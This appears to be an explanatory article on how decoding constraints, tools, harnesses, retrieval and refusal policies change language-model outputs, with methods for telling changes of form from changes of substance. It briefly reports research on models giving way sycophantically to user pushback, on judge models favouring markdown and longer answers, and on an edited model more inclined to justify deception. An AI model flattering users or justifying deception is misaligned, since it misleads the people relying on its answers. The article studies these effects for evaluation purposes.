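# How Decoding Constraints, Tools, Retrieval and Refusal Policies Change Language Model Behaviour

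## What the interventions act on and what counts as a change of substance

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on such models, but they rarely offer a model on its own. They may restrict which words it can produce, so that other software can read the output. They may connect it to a calculator, a web browser or a store of documents. They train or instruct it to refuse certain requests, and add filters to block others. Each of these is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a model, its input, its decoding (the step that turns predictions into text) or its surroundings. One can see the effect of an intervention by comparing behaviour with and without it.

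Some interventions change only how an answer looks, while others change the answer itself, the reasoning behind it, or what the system can do. A bank that makes its chatbot reply in a fixed format wants the same answers in a new layout, but whether it gets them has to be tested. Testing this requires first knowing where in the system each intervention acts.

### Predicting and choosing the next token

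A language model reads and produces *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

At each step, the model outputs only a probability for every token, and picking one is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is true.

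The decoder may first reshape the model's probabilities for the next token, and it then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The decoder adds the drawn token to the text, the model computes probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the decoder draws a token that marks the end.

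Suppose someone asks a model whether 2,021 is prime. It is not, because 43 times 47 is 2,021. Suppose also that the only first tokens with any real chance are "No", "Yes", and "Let", which opens a worked solution such as "Let us try the small primes". The table shows how some common decoder settings affect invented probabilities for these tokens.

| First token | From the model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Two most probable only |
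|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Let | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

Temperature is a setting $T$ that raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. The last column shows top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, in this case "No".

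Developers have a good reason to cut off improbable tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold about 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, a decoder that samples from the full distribution will then almost certainly pick at least one, and the model conditions everything afterwards on that token.

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) states that temperature does not change what the model knows, only how decoding explores a distribution that the model has already fixed. The first column of numbers is indeed the same at every setting. But the user sees only one reply, and the wrong answer comes up a fifth of the time at one temperature and a third of the time at another. The last setting also removes the only opening that leads to a reply with some working. A change to the decoder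 can therefore alter both answers and reasoning while the model stays the same.

### One request through a deployed system

Now put the same question to a finished product, say a homework helper that a school has licensed.

The developer sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, long before the question arrives. Pretraining on a huge body of text makes the model a text predictor. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests, though according to the superficial alignment hypothesis this stage teaches little beyond style. Of the interventions that affect how the model handles the question, only post-training changes the weights.

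When the student presses enter, an input filter, often a small separate classifier or a list of rules, may check the question. It can stop the request before the main model runs. If the question passes, software assembles the prompt from the school's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools, and perhaps passages found by searching the school's documents (retrieval). The model receives all this as one long string of tokens, and any part of it can shift the probabilities.

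At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the decoder uses these probabilities to pick one. *Constrained decoding* changes how the decoder picks by blocking every token that would break a required format or rule. The rule is often a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields and value types that an output must have. Anthropic's *structured outputs* documentation describes a commercial version that guarantees that replies fit the developer's schema and can do the same for the inputs that a model passes to tools.

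If the helper has tools, the model's output may be a request to use one, such as a line of code that divides 2,021 by each small prime. The model cannot run code, so the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, does. The harness then pastes the result into the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this as often as the task requires. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what goes into the model's input at each turn, one carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and one ends the episode. Finally, an output filter may inspect the finished reply and block or replace it.

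A single product decision can act at several of these points. A developer can produce refusals through post-training, a line in the system prompt or a filter, and many products use all three. A developer who wants output in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, usually asks for it in the prompt and also switches on a token mask in the decoder. If the answers change when both are introduced together, the developer cannot tell which one caused the change. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated their effects by running the same prompts with and without the mask.

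### Four questions

*Form* is wording, layout, length, language or markup that can vary while the answer stays the same. *Substance* is the answer or action itself, the reasoning that supports it, or what the model or system is able to do. Since substance covers such different things, it is not much use to ask whether an intervention changed "the substance". It is better to ask four narrower questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

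1. Did only the presentation change?
2. Did the answer or action change?
3. Did the reasoning change?
4. Did what can be achieved at all change?

Suppose that the homework helper, without any intervention, replies that 2,021 is not prime because it equals 43 times 47. A schema with two fields turns this into `{"prime": false, "factors": [43, 47]}`, which changes only the presentation. Lee and colleagues hold that a format requirement should specify how content looks and leave performance unchanged, so any fall in accuracy shows that the format did something more. This standard is demanding because only the presentation may change, so the answer to the first question is yes only if the answer to each of the other three is no.

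If the school then requires one-word replies, the helper has no room for working. The number 2,021 looks prime because it has no small factors, so the helper might well change its answer to "Yes". For a system that takes actions, the equivalent would be a different action, such as an edit to another file or a payment to another account.

An intervention can change a model's reasoning without changing its answer. Asked whether 2,021 is prime, a model without tools might work through the small primes in text until it finds that 43 is a divisor. With a code interpreter, it might write a short program and report the result. With a retrieved list of primes in its prompt, it might note that 2,021 is missing from the list. The answer is "No" each time, but it rests on different grounds and could go wrong in different ways, through an arithmetic slip, a bug or a misprint in the list. A test that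 checks only the first word of the reply would miss these differences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that two models can agree on the first token and still diverge in how they elaborate, hedge, justify or frame an answer. The working a model prints is also output, and may not be what produced the answer.

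The fourth question is about a range of tasks, so no single reply can settle it. The code interpreter adds little for 2,021, which the model could handle anyway, but it makes a large difference for a 300-digit number. A standard primality test then takes about a thousand multiplications of 300-digit numbers. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, but the longhand working would run to tens of millions of digits, far more than a model can write in a reply. The helper therefore needs the interpreter to do better than guess.

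Finally, suppose the school forbids the helper to solve homework problems, so the student gets a hint and a polite refusal. The reply has changed, and the student can no longer get a solution from the helper, but the model can still factor 2,021 as well as before. The answer to the fourth question, whether what can be achieved has changed, therefore depends on whether the question concerns the model or the system.

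### The model and the system

The confusion between "model" and "system" extends beyond engineering. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found the boundary between the terms unclear in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. By these definitions, the weights are part of the model, but the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the temperature setting are not. A trained filter is harder to classify because it has trained parameters of its own, and Sun and colleagues allow that it may sometimes count as part of a model. However, removing the filter leaves the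 main model's weights unchanged, which is a good reason to treat it as part of the surrounding system.

Adding a calculator therefore extends the system without changing the model. The rest of the system can have a large effect on performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

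Part of such a gap may come from the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark, though, rather than from the harness itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced a bare-bones one. The same paper found that whether a harness helps or hurts depends on the model inside it, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. An agent's benchmark score therefore describes a particular model and harness together, and nobody can measure "the harness effect" once and subtract it from every model's score.

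### Withdrawing the intervention

Another useful test is whether the effect disappears when the intervention is removed. Token masks, system prompts, retrieved documents, tools and filters leave the weights unchanged, so a fresh request without them runs as it would have before. In a continuing conversation, the effect can persist because earlier replies stay in the prompt, and a model that has just refused three times conditions on those refusals. Tools can also leave lasting changes, such as altered files or sent messages.

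A developer cannot switch off post-training in this way, and can undo it only by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights. The exception is an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a frozen model. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model, but a developer can detach them.

Anthropic has published something close to a removal test. It offers the same weights in two configurations, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the arrangement continues in version 5.2. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's version 5.1 scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, on which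 Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the figures alone don't rule out chance. But Anthropic's own footnote attributes the gap to tasks on which its safeguards intervened, so the gap reflects the system around the model rather than the model's ability.

A remedy at one level may also fail to fix a problem at the other. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not affect it.

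An effect that disappears when the intervention is removed can still be a change of substance. For example, the helper can test a 300-digit number with a code interpreter but not without it, so the change is substantive even though it is fully reversible. Removing an intervention helps locate its effect, but whether that effect matters depends on what the output is for.

Whether a difference between two outputs is one of form or substance depends on how the output will be used. Adding "probably" to "Canberra" does not change the mark in a quiz, but adding it to "these two drugs are safe together" may prompt a patient to check with a pharmacist. A human reader can overlook a missing bracket, but a payment program that cannot parse the reply cannot use any of it. The factors of 2,021 are optional for a student who only wants to know whether it is prime, but they are most of the answer for a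 teacher marking the proof. An evaluator therefore has to decide which differences count before looking at any outputs, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome change as style or to present a trivial one as a finding.

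## How to set up a comparison that separates content from form

After deciding which differences count, the evaluator writes the prompts and keeps them identical in every condition. They then change one component of the system at a time and sample each condition several times, including the one with no intervention. Next, they score what the replies mean separately from how they look. Finally, they compare the conditions question by question rather than comparing two averages. Each step rules out some explanation other than the intervention for any difference they find.

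### Changing one thing

An ideal control differs from the treated condition in a single respect. Huang and Zhang (2026) came close to this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where they studied how readily models give way to a user who disagrees. They sent each model a transcript with a question, an answer, a line of pushback and a request to answer again. For the control, they deleted the pushback and kept every other byte. They then subtracted the rate of changed answers in the control from the rate under pushback, because models also change their answers when nobody objects. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the control rate reached 26% on part of an arithmetic test. Without the control, Huang and Zhang would have counted all of those changes as giving way.

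Most interventions change several things at once, so the control should reproduce everything about the intervention except the part thought to cause the effect. For example, giving a model a tool also adds a description of the tool to the prompt. A fair control therefore offers a no-op tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on 30 questions that a model had answered wrongly. When the experimenters added a vector to the model's internal states, the model refused 30% of the questions and began nearly every reply with the word "As", as in "As of 2024". When they left the internal states alone and forced "As" as the first token, the model refused 37%. With so few questions the two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the opening word alone may explain the whole effect,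 without any change in how the model handles gaps in its knowledge.

### Running the unchanged model twice

Because the decoder draws tokens at random, a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the homework helper answers a certain question "No" 70% of the time and "Yes" 30% of the time. Two runs under the same conditions will then give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose answer changes between two conditions, and it is usually above zero even when the conditions are the same. A single run with an intervention and a single run without it are therefore not enough to tell how many flips the intervention caused. Running the unchanged model twice gives a baseline flip rate for comparison.

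The baseline rate of changed answers, measured by repeating the same prompt, can be large. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) measured how often models change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. For three closed models, they also repeated every question in the original order. GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0% of its answers when the options were reordered and 16.8% when the prompt stayed the same. The figures were 6.7% and 6.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 1.6% and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Reordering had a clearly larger effect than repetition only for Luna, and even there most of the changes would have occurred without reordering. In the open-weight models they studied, changed answers were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, as one would expect if uncertainty causes the changes.

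The total can stay nearly the same between runs even when individual verdicts change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 of 18 in a repeat run with the same prompts, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same.

An evaluator also cannot use another model's baseline, because the amount of noise varies between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of a set of models in which 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) flipped. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a flip rate of 10.9%. Two runs are the minimum, and they give only one estimate of the noise. If the model's provider had a temporary problem during one of them, an evaluator could not tell this apart from an unusually erratic model. It is safer to do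 more runs and alternate the conditions, so that a temporary problem affects all of them.

If an intervention is tested only on questions that the model got right the first time, accuracy will fall even if the intervention does nothing, because some of those first answers were lucky. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time, for example, will get it wrong in 30% of reruns. Huang and Zhang saw the same effect when they put a model's less usual answer into the transcript. Most of the flips that followed were returns to the model's usual answer and had little to do with the user's objection.

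### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A school tests its homework helper on 500 yes-or-no questions, and the helper gets 350 right. The school then runs the helper three more times, first unchanged and then once with each of two interventions. The table compares each of these runs with the first test.

| Later run | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy | Flip rate |
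|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged helper | 40 | 40 | 70% | 16% |
| Intervention A | 90 | 40 | 60% | 26% |
| Intervention B | 90 | 90 | 70% | 36% |

Intervention A costs ten points of accuracy. To see whether chance could produce such a loss, one can use McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on the same questions. Let $b$ be the number of questions that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. If the intervention has no effect on accuracy, a question that flips is equally likely to flip in either direction, so $b$ and $c$ should be about the same. The test statistic is

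$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-40)^2}{130} = \frac{2500}{130} \approx 19.2$$

By chance, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty and 19.2 about one time in 90,000. Some researchers subtract one from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more conservative. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version, which would give 18.5 here. The formula omits the 370 questions that did not flip, because a question with the same result in both conditions is no evidence of a difference between them.

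The formula is an approximation that works badly when few questions flip. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, switches to an exact calculation below 25 flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. If each of the nine changes were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time (20 of 512 cases).

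A significance test does not measure the size of an effect, so it should be reported with an interval. For intervention A, the loss is ten points, with a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 14.4. A school that tries many interventions will eventually find one that passes the test by luck. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of answer stability in multiple-choice tests, made 36 comparisons on each benchmark and used a stricter significance threshold to account for them.

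Intervention B flipped 36% of the answers, against 16% when the school simply ran the helper again. Ninety answers became wrong and ninety became right, so accuracy did not change and the McNemar statistic is zero, but the changes still affected the students who asked those questions. Accuracy can never change by more than the flip rate, as Ok and colleagues point out for reordered options, but a high flip rate is compatible with no change in accuracy.

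There are two ways in which B could have raised the flip rate. It might have pushed the helper towards different answers on particular questions, or it might have made the helper more erratic, as a higher temperature would. To find out, the school needs to run B twice as well. Suppose that the helper answers "Yes" to a question with probability $p$ normally and $q$ under B. Subtracting the average disagreement within each condition from the disagreement between them leaves

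$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

The result is zero only if B leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two runs under B disagree on 16% of the questions, as two runs of the unchanged helper do, the excess is the full 20 points and B has changed many answers quite consistently. If they disagree on 36%, the average disagreement within conditions is 26%, so the excess is only 10 points and much of B's effect was to add noise.

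### Scoring the meaning of a reply

A program can score yes-or-no answers, but for essays, explanations or research proposals, evaluators now often use another language model as the judge, and its scores depend on presentation as well as content.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured bias towards formatting by showing five model judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings and bullet points. On a scale where zero means no bias, two Google models scored 0.76 and 0.72 in favour of markdown, Anthropic's Claude 0.68, Meta's Llama 0.40 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.10. Markdown may be easier to read, but most of the models favoured it more than people did. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it between 73% and 97%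 of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The order in which the judge saw the responses, a greater concern in earlier research, made almost no difference.

This bias is a particular problem when testing an intervention that affects style. If the intervention adds bullet points and the judge prefers them, the treated model will appear to have improved on every question. Adding more questions averages out the judge's random errors but not this preference, so it only makes the false result more precise.

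The most direct check is to change a response's form, keep its content, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) does this for research ideas with a benchmark that presents the same idea in different writing styles. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) changes only the language of the responses and counts how often the judge's decision flips. It also swaps the order of the two responses, since order and language can interact, and uses McNemar's test to check whether the change of language makes the judge less accurate. If the concern is markup, an evaluator can strip it out before scoring.

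Length needs a separate check, because Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Ye and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to favour longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, measures this tendency on pairs for which the better answer is already known. Length bias is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that scores 85% when the better answer is longer and 65% when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 points, and one should not trust it to assess an intervention that makes replies longer.

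### An accuracy gain that came with a change of language

An accurate count of correct answers can mislead if it leaves out part of the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 250 school maths problems in each of eleven languages. While the model read each problem, they edited its internal states to weaken the components associated with particular languages. Earlier researchers had proposed such edits because they thought these components interfere with reasoning. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of the edit and counted how many answers were correct and how many were in the language of the problem.

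| Condition | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Edit with the highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Edit with the highest score for both | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit that raised accuracy most, by three points, also left about a fifth of the replies in a different language from the problem, and the share of replies that fully completed the task fell by almost nine points. Only three of the 37 edits improved on the unedited model by this stricter standard. The best gained 1.6 points, but that gain may not hold on new problems because the researchers selected the edit on the same problems they used to score it.

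To test whether a change of language could produce the edit's accuracy gain on its own, Punglia and colleagues left the model's internal states alone and changed the prompt. They kept the problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in Chinese. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of replies in the right language fell by 95 points. Working in a language that the model handles better is enough to produce a gain of this size, so the extra correct answers are no evidence that the edit removed any interference. Some of the gain may also come from the experiment's 512-token limit on replies. Without any edit, 79% of the Telugu replies reached this limit, so an edit that moves the model into a language that needs fewer tokens may help simply by letting it finish.

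Accuracy can improve without the model replying in the wrong language more often. When another model, GLM-Z1, was given English examples and an explicit instruction to reply in the language of the problem, it got 74.6% of the answers right, compared with 70.8% for the original prompt, and used the right language slightly more often.

### A change of style that altered answers

The maths experiment was meant to change content but also changed form. Han (2026) describes the opposite case in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, where training meant to change form also changed content. Han post-trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short, plain Korean prose. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The examples had nothing to do with social bias, but the model's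 behaviour on a bias test changed too. The test contains 8,139 questions that invite a stereotype but can't be answered from the accompanying text, so the correct response is "unknown". In three separate training runs, the share of these questions that the model answered anyway rose by 1.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

Any further training might have done that, so Han also trained the model on the same prompts with the original long answers. The share fell by 1.5 points on average, which suggests that the text of the answers mattered. But the rewritten answers were both shorter and in a new style, and either change could have been responsible.

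To separate the effect of length from that of rewriting, Han made a third set of training answers by cutting the long ones off at the end of a sentence, at about the length of the short, restyled ones. Han decided in advance to attribute the effect to length if training on the cut answers gave results like the restyled ones, and to rewriting if it gave results like the long ones. The three runs on the cut answers came out at −0.6, −0.01 and −0.9 points, between the other two groups and overlapping with neither, so neither length nor rewriting alone explains the difference.

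The reason seems to be that cutting an answer short also changes its content, since qualifications often come at the end. The cut reduced the share of training answers with hedges from 52% to 24%, and the share with clarifying questions from 34% to 9%. A fourth version, short but with the hedges kept, might have confirmed or ruled out this explanation, but its three runs gave −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, which are too scattered to support any conclusion.

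These effects are small and easy to misjudge, as Han's checks show. McNemar's test treats every question as independent, but the questions come from only 264 templates and many share most of their wording. When Han accounted for this, two of the three restyled models were no longer distinguishable from the original. The gap between the restyled models and those trained on long answers remained, at 2.3 points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). The hardware and software that run the model also matter. In a single trial, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision raised the share of answered questions by 3.1 points, more than any of the style training did.

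Han's second test concerned investment advice. After the style training, the model gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the risk warnings that Korean industry rules call for. The training had also shortened the replies, leaving less room for warnings. Han adjusted for length statistically but discarded the result, because adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can remove or even reverse a real effect. Instead, Han told both models how long their replies should be. At 400 or 800 characters, the restyled model gave 3 to 5 percentage points fewer warnings than the original, and at 100 or 200 characters there was no detectable difference. Shorter replies are therefore enough to produce most of the loss, but this does not prove that the training caused the loss by shortening replies. Han also warns that the records for this test are not enough to confirm which model produced which replies.

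The changes in style also affected the automatic scoring. Han counted warnings with two detectors, one strict about wording and one loose. The strict detector confirmed 99% of the warnings the loose one found in replies from a model trained to give warnings, but only 44% of those it found in replies from the restyled model. The measured number of warnings therefore depended on the detector, more so for some models than for others. In the bias test, the scoring program discarded 416 replies from one model as unreadable. In 146 of them the model had named an option, but the program missed the letter because a Korean character followed it without a space.

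### Looking for differences that nobody predicted

Shortening a model's replies may also change its investment warnings, which few people would think to check. Pope and colleagues have automated the search for such side effects. They sort a large bank of prompts into groups by topic, then have the original and modified models answer the same prompts with the same decoder settings. For each group, a strong language model reads about 20 responses from each model and describes in a few sentences how they differ.

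At this stage the description is only a guess, because a long enough search will find some difference between any two sets of responses. Pope and colleagues therefore test it on responses to other prompts. A second language model receives the description and one new response, without the name of the model that wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the original model rather than the modified one. The result for each description is the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random response from the modified one, which is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. A description of chance differences should get about 0.5, because those differences do not help the second model recognise new responses.

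With 135 descriptions to test, about seven would pass an ordinary 5% test even if the two models were identical. Pope and colleagues deal with this through the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the $M$ descriptions by their p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there is no real difference. It then finds the largest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

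and accepts the descriptions up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues planted differences for it to find. They instructed one copy of a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist, and searched for differences using prompts on other subjects. The method recovered all 36 personas in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups revealed the planted persona. Some personas were much harder to find. Only 10% of the groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play the part.

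They then applied the method to three real interventions. For each of three prompt banks, the table shows the average number of descriptions that passed the test over three runs.

| Intervention | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Sentences to complete (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
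| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | under 1 |

The distilled model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it reasoned step by step more often. It also rejected harmful proposals more consistently. Nobody had directly trained it to do this, but it may have learned this behaviour from DeepSeek-R1.

In the knowledge-editing experiment, the researchers changed ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" barely detected the edits, with an average shift of 0.015. In longer responses, however, the edited model repeatedly drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more likely to justify deception.

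The unlearning experiment used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's personality and values showed no detectable change. When completing sentences, many of them about real people, it left blanks or made things up slightly more often.

An empty result means only that the method found no differences with those prompts. If Pope and colleagues had used only the personality statements, the unlearned model would have looked unharmed. The method also looks at typical responses, so it can miss rare failures. Its results also depend on the choice of the second language model. When the researchers replaced that model with a different one, the average number of confirmed differences for knowledge editing fell from 29 to 14.

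The method also cannot show whether a difference is one of form or substance. A description passes if it helps to tell the two models apart, and it usually mixes tone, layout and content. A description that mentions both step-by-step reasoning and a commitment to honesty could pass because of the numbered steps alone. An evaluator still has to test each part of such a description separately. For the edited Llama model, that would mean asking ordinary factual questions and checking whether the answers are still correct when they digress about Albania.

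## How decoding constraints change the probabilities of answers

Constrained decoding changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed rule, so we can work out part of its effect without running an experiment.

### From a grammar to a mask

The developer starts with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Software can derive one from a JSON schema. Before each new token, a program called a checker uses the output so far to determine which tokens could still lead to a complete valid output. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and picks a token as usual. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this works with any decoding method, greedy or random, but requires access to the model's probabilities at each step.

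*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a JSON object with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Without a mask, the model writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`, which has the right content but lacks several quotation marks and has a stray comma before the closing brace. With the mask, it writes `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`. The mask prevents the model from writing `city` straight after the opening brace, because the grammar requires a quotation mark there.

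The checker is hard to build because a single token may hold a whole unit of the grammar (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several (`}]`). It also has to judge tens of thousands of tokens within milliseconds, so engineers rely on shortcuts. Bhat and colleagues report that some optimised engines let invalid outputs through and others block tokens they should allow. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove one algorithm correct, and in the process found that its published version could end an output partway through a unit.

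Write $P(v \mid s)$ for the model's probability of token $v$ after the text $s$, and $A(s)$ for the set of tokens that the checker allows. The masked probability is

$$P_C(v \mid s) = \begin{cases} P(v \mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } v \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in A(s)} P(u \mid s)$$

$Z$ is the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" a probability of 0.3, and a grammar allows the homework helper to open only with one of these two tokens. $Z$ is then 0.9. The mask has the same effect as keeping the two most probable tokens, and "No" is still twice as likely as "Yes". Masking preserves the ratios between allowed tokens at a single step, but not the ratios between complete outputs.

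### Masking is not the same as discarding invalid outputs

It would be natural to expect a masked model to produce the valid outputs it would have produced anyway, in the same proportions. One can get exactly that by sampling complete replies without a mask and throwing away the invalid ones, a method called rejection sampling. Its outputs follow the model's distribution *conditioned* on validity:

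$$Q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w' \text{ valid}} P(w')} \quad \text{for every valid output } w$$

Suppose a model starts its reply with opening A 90% of the time and with opening B 10% of the time. The output is valid only 1% of the time after A, but always valid after B. Of 1,000 unmasked replies, on average 900 start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, all of them valid. So 9 of the 109 valid replies, or about 8%, start with A.

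Step-by-step masking gives A 90% of the time. Both openings can lead to a valid output, so the mask leaves the probabilities at the first step unchanged. After A, the mask forces a continuation that the model would otherwise choose once in a hundred attempts.

To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, a decoder would have to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this chance the expected future grammaticality. Writing it as $c$, the correct probabilities are

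$$Q(v \mid s) = \frac{P(v \mid s)\,c(s,v)}{\sum_u P(u \mid s)\,c(s,u)}$$

In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's probability is again about 8%. Masking in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever it is above zero. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that the two methods agree at a given step exactly when $c$ is the same for every allowed token.

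Park and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to demonstrate the problem. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under this grammar, the strings ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because 00000 was the only string left whenever the decoder drew 0 as the first digit.

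Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning in Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, out of a maximum of 1. For strings of 16 balanced brackets, it was 0.996. The bracket case is extreme because the unmasked model had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid string.

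Researchers usually treat the conditional distribution as the ideal. *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking makes the smallest possible change at each step in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Conditioning makes the smallest change to the distribution of whole outputs. If each opening in the example has a single valid completion, masking moves the distribution by 4.1 units and conditioning by 2.2.

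But the smallest change to the text isn't always the smallest change to the answers. Suppose A is "No", which the model nearly always follows with an explanation that the grammar forbids, and B is "Yes", after which it stops. The model gives "No" nine times the probability of "Yes", and masking preserves this ratio. Conditioning makes "Yes" eleven times as likely as "No", only because the model tends to explain its negative answers. Conditioning is the better target when an opening has few valid continuations because the model would otherwise have generated content that the grammar cannot express, as with Mixtral's binary strings. When the invalid continuations differ from valid ones only in layout, masking may distort the answer less.

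### Approximating the conditional distribution

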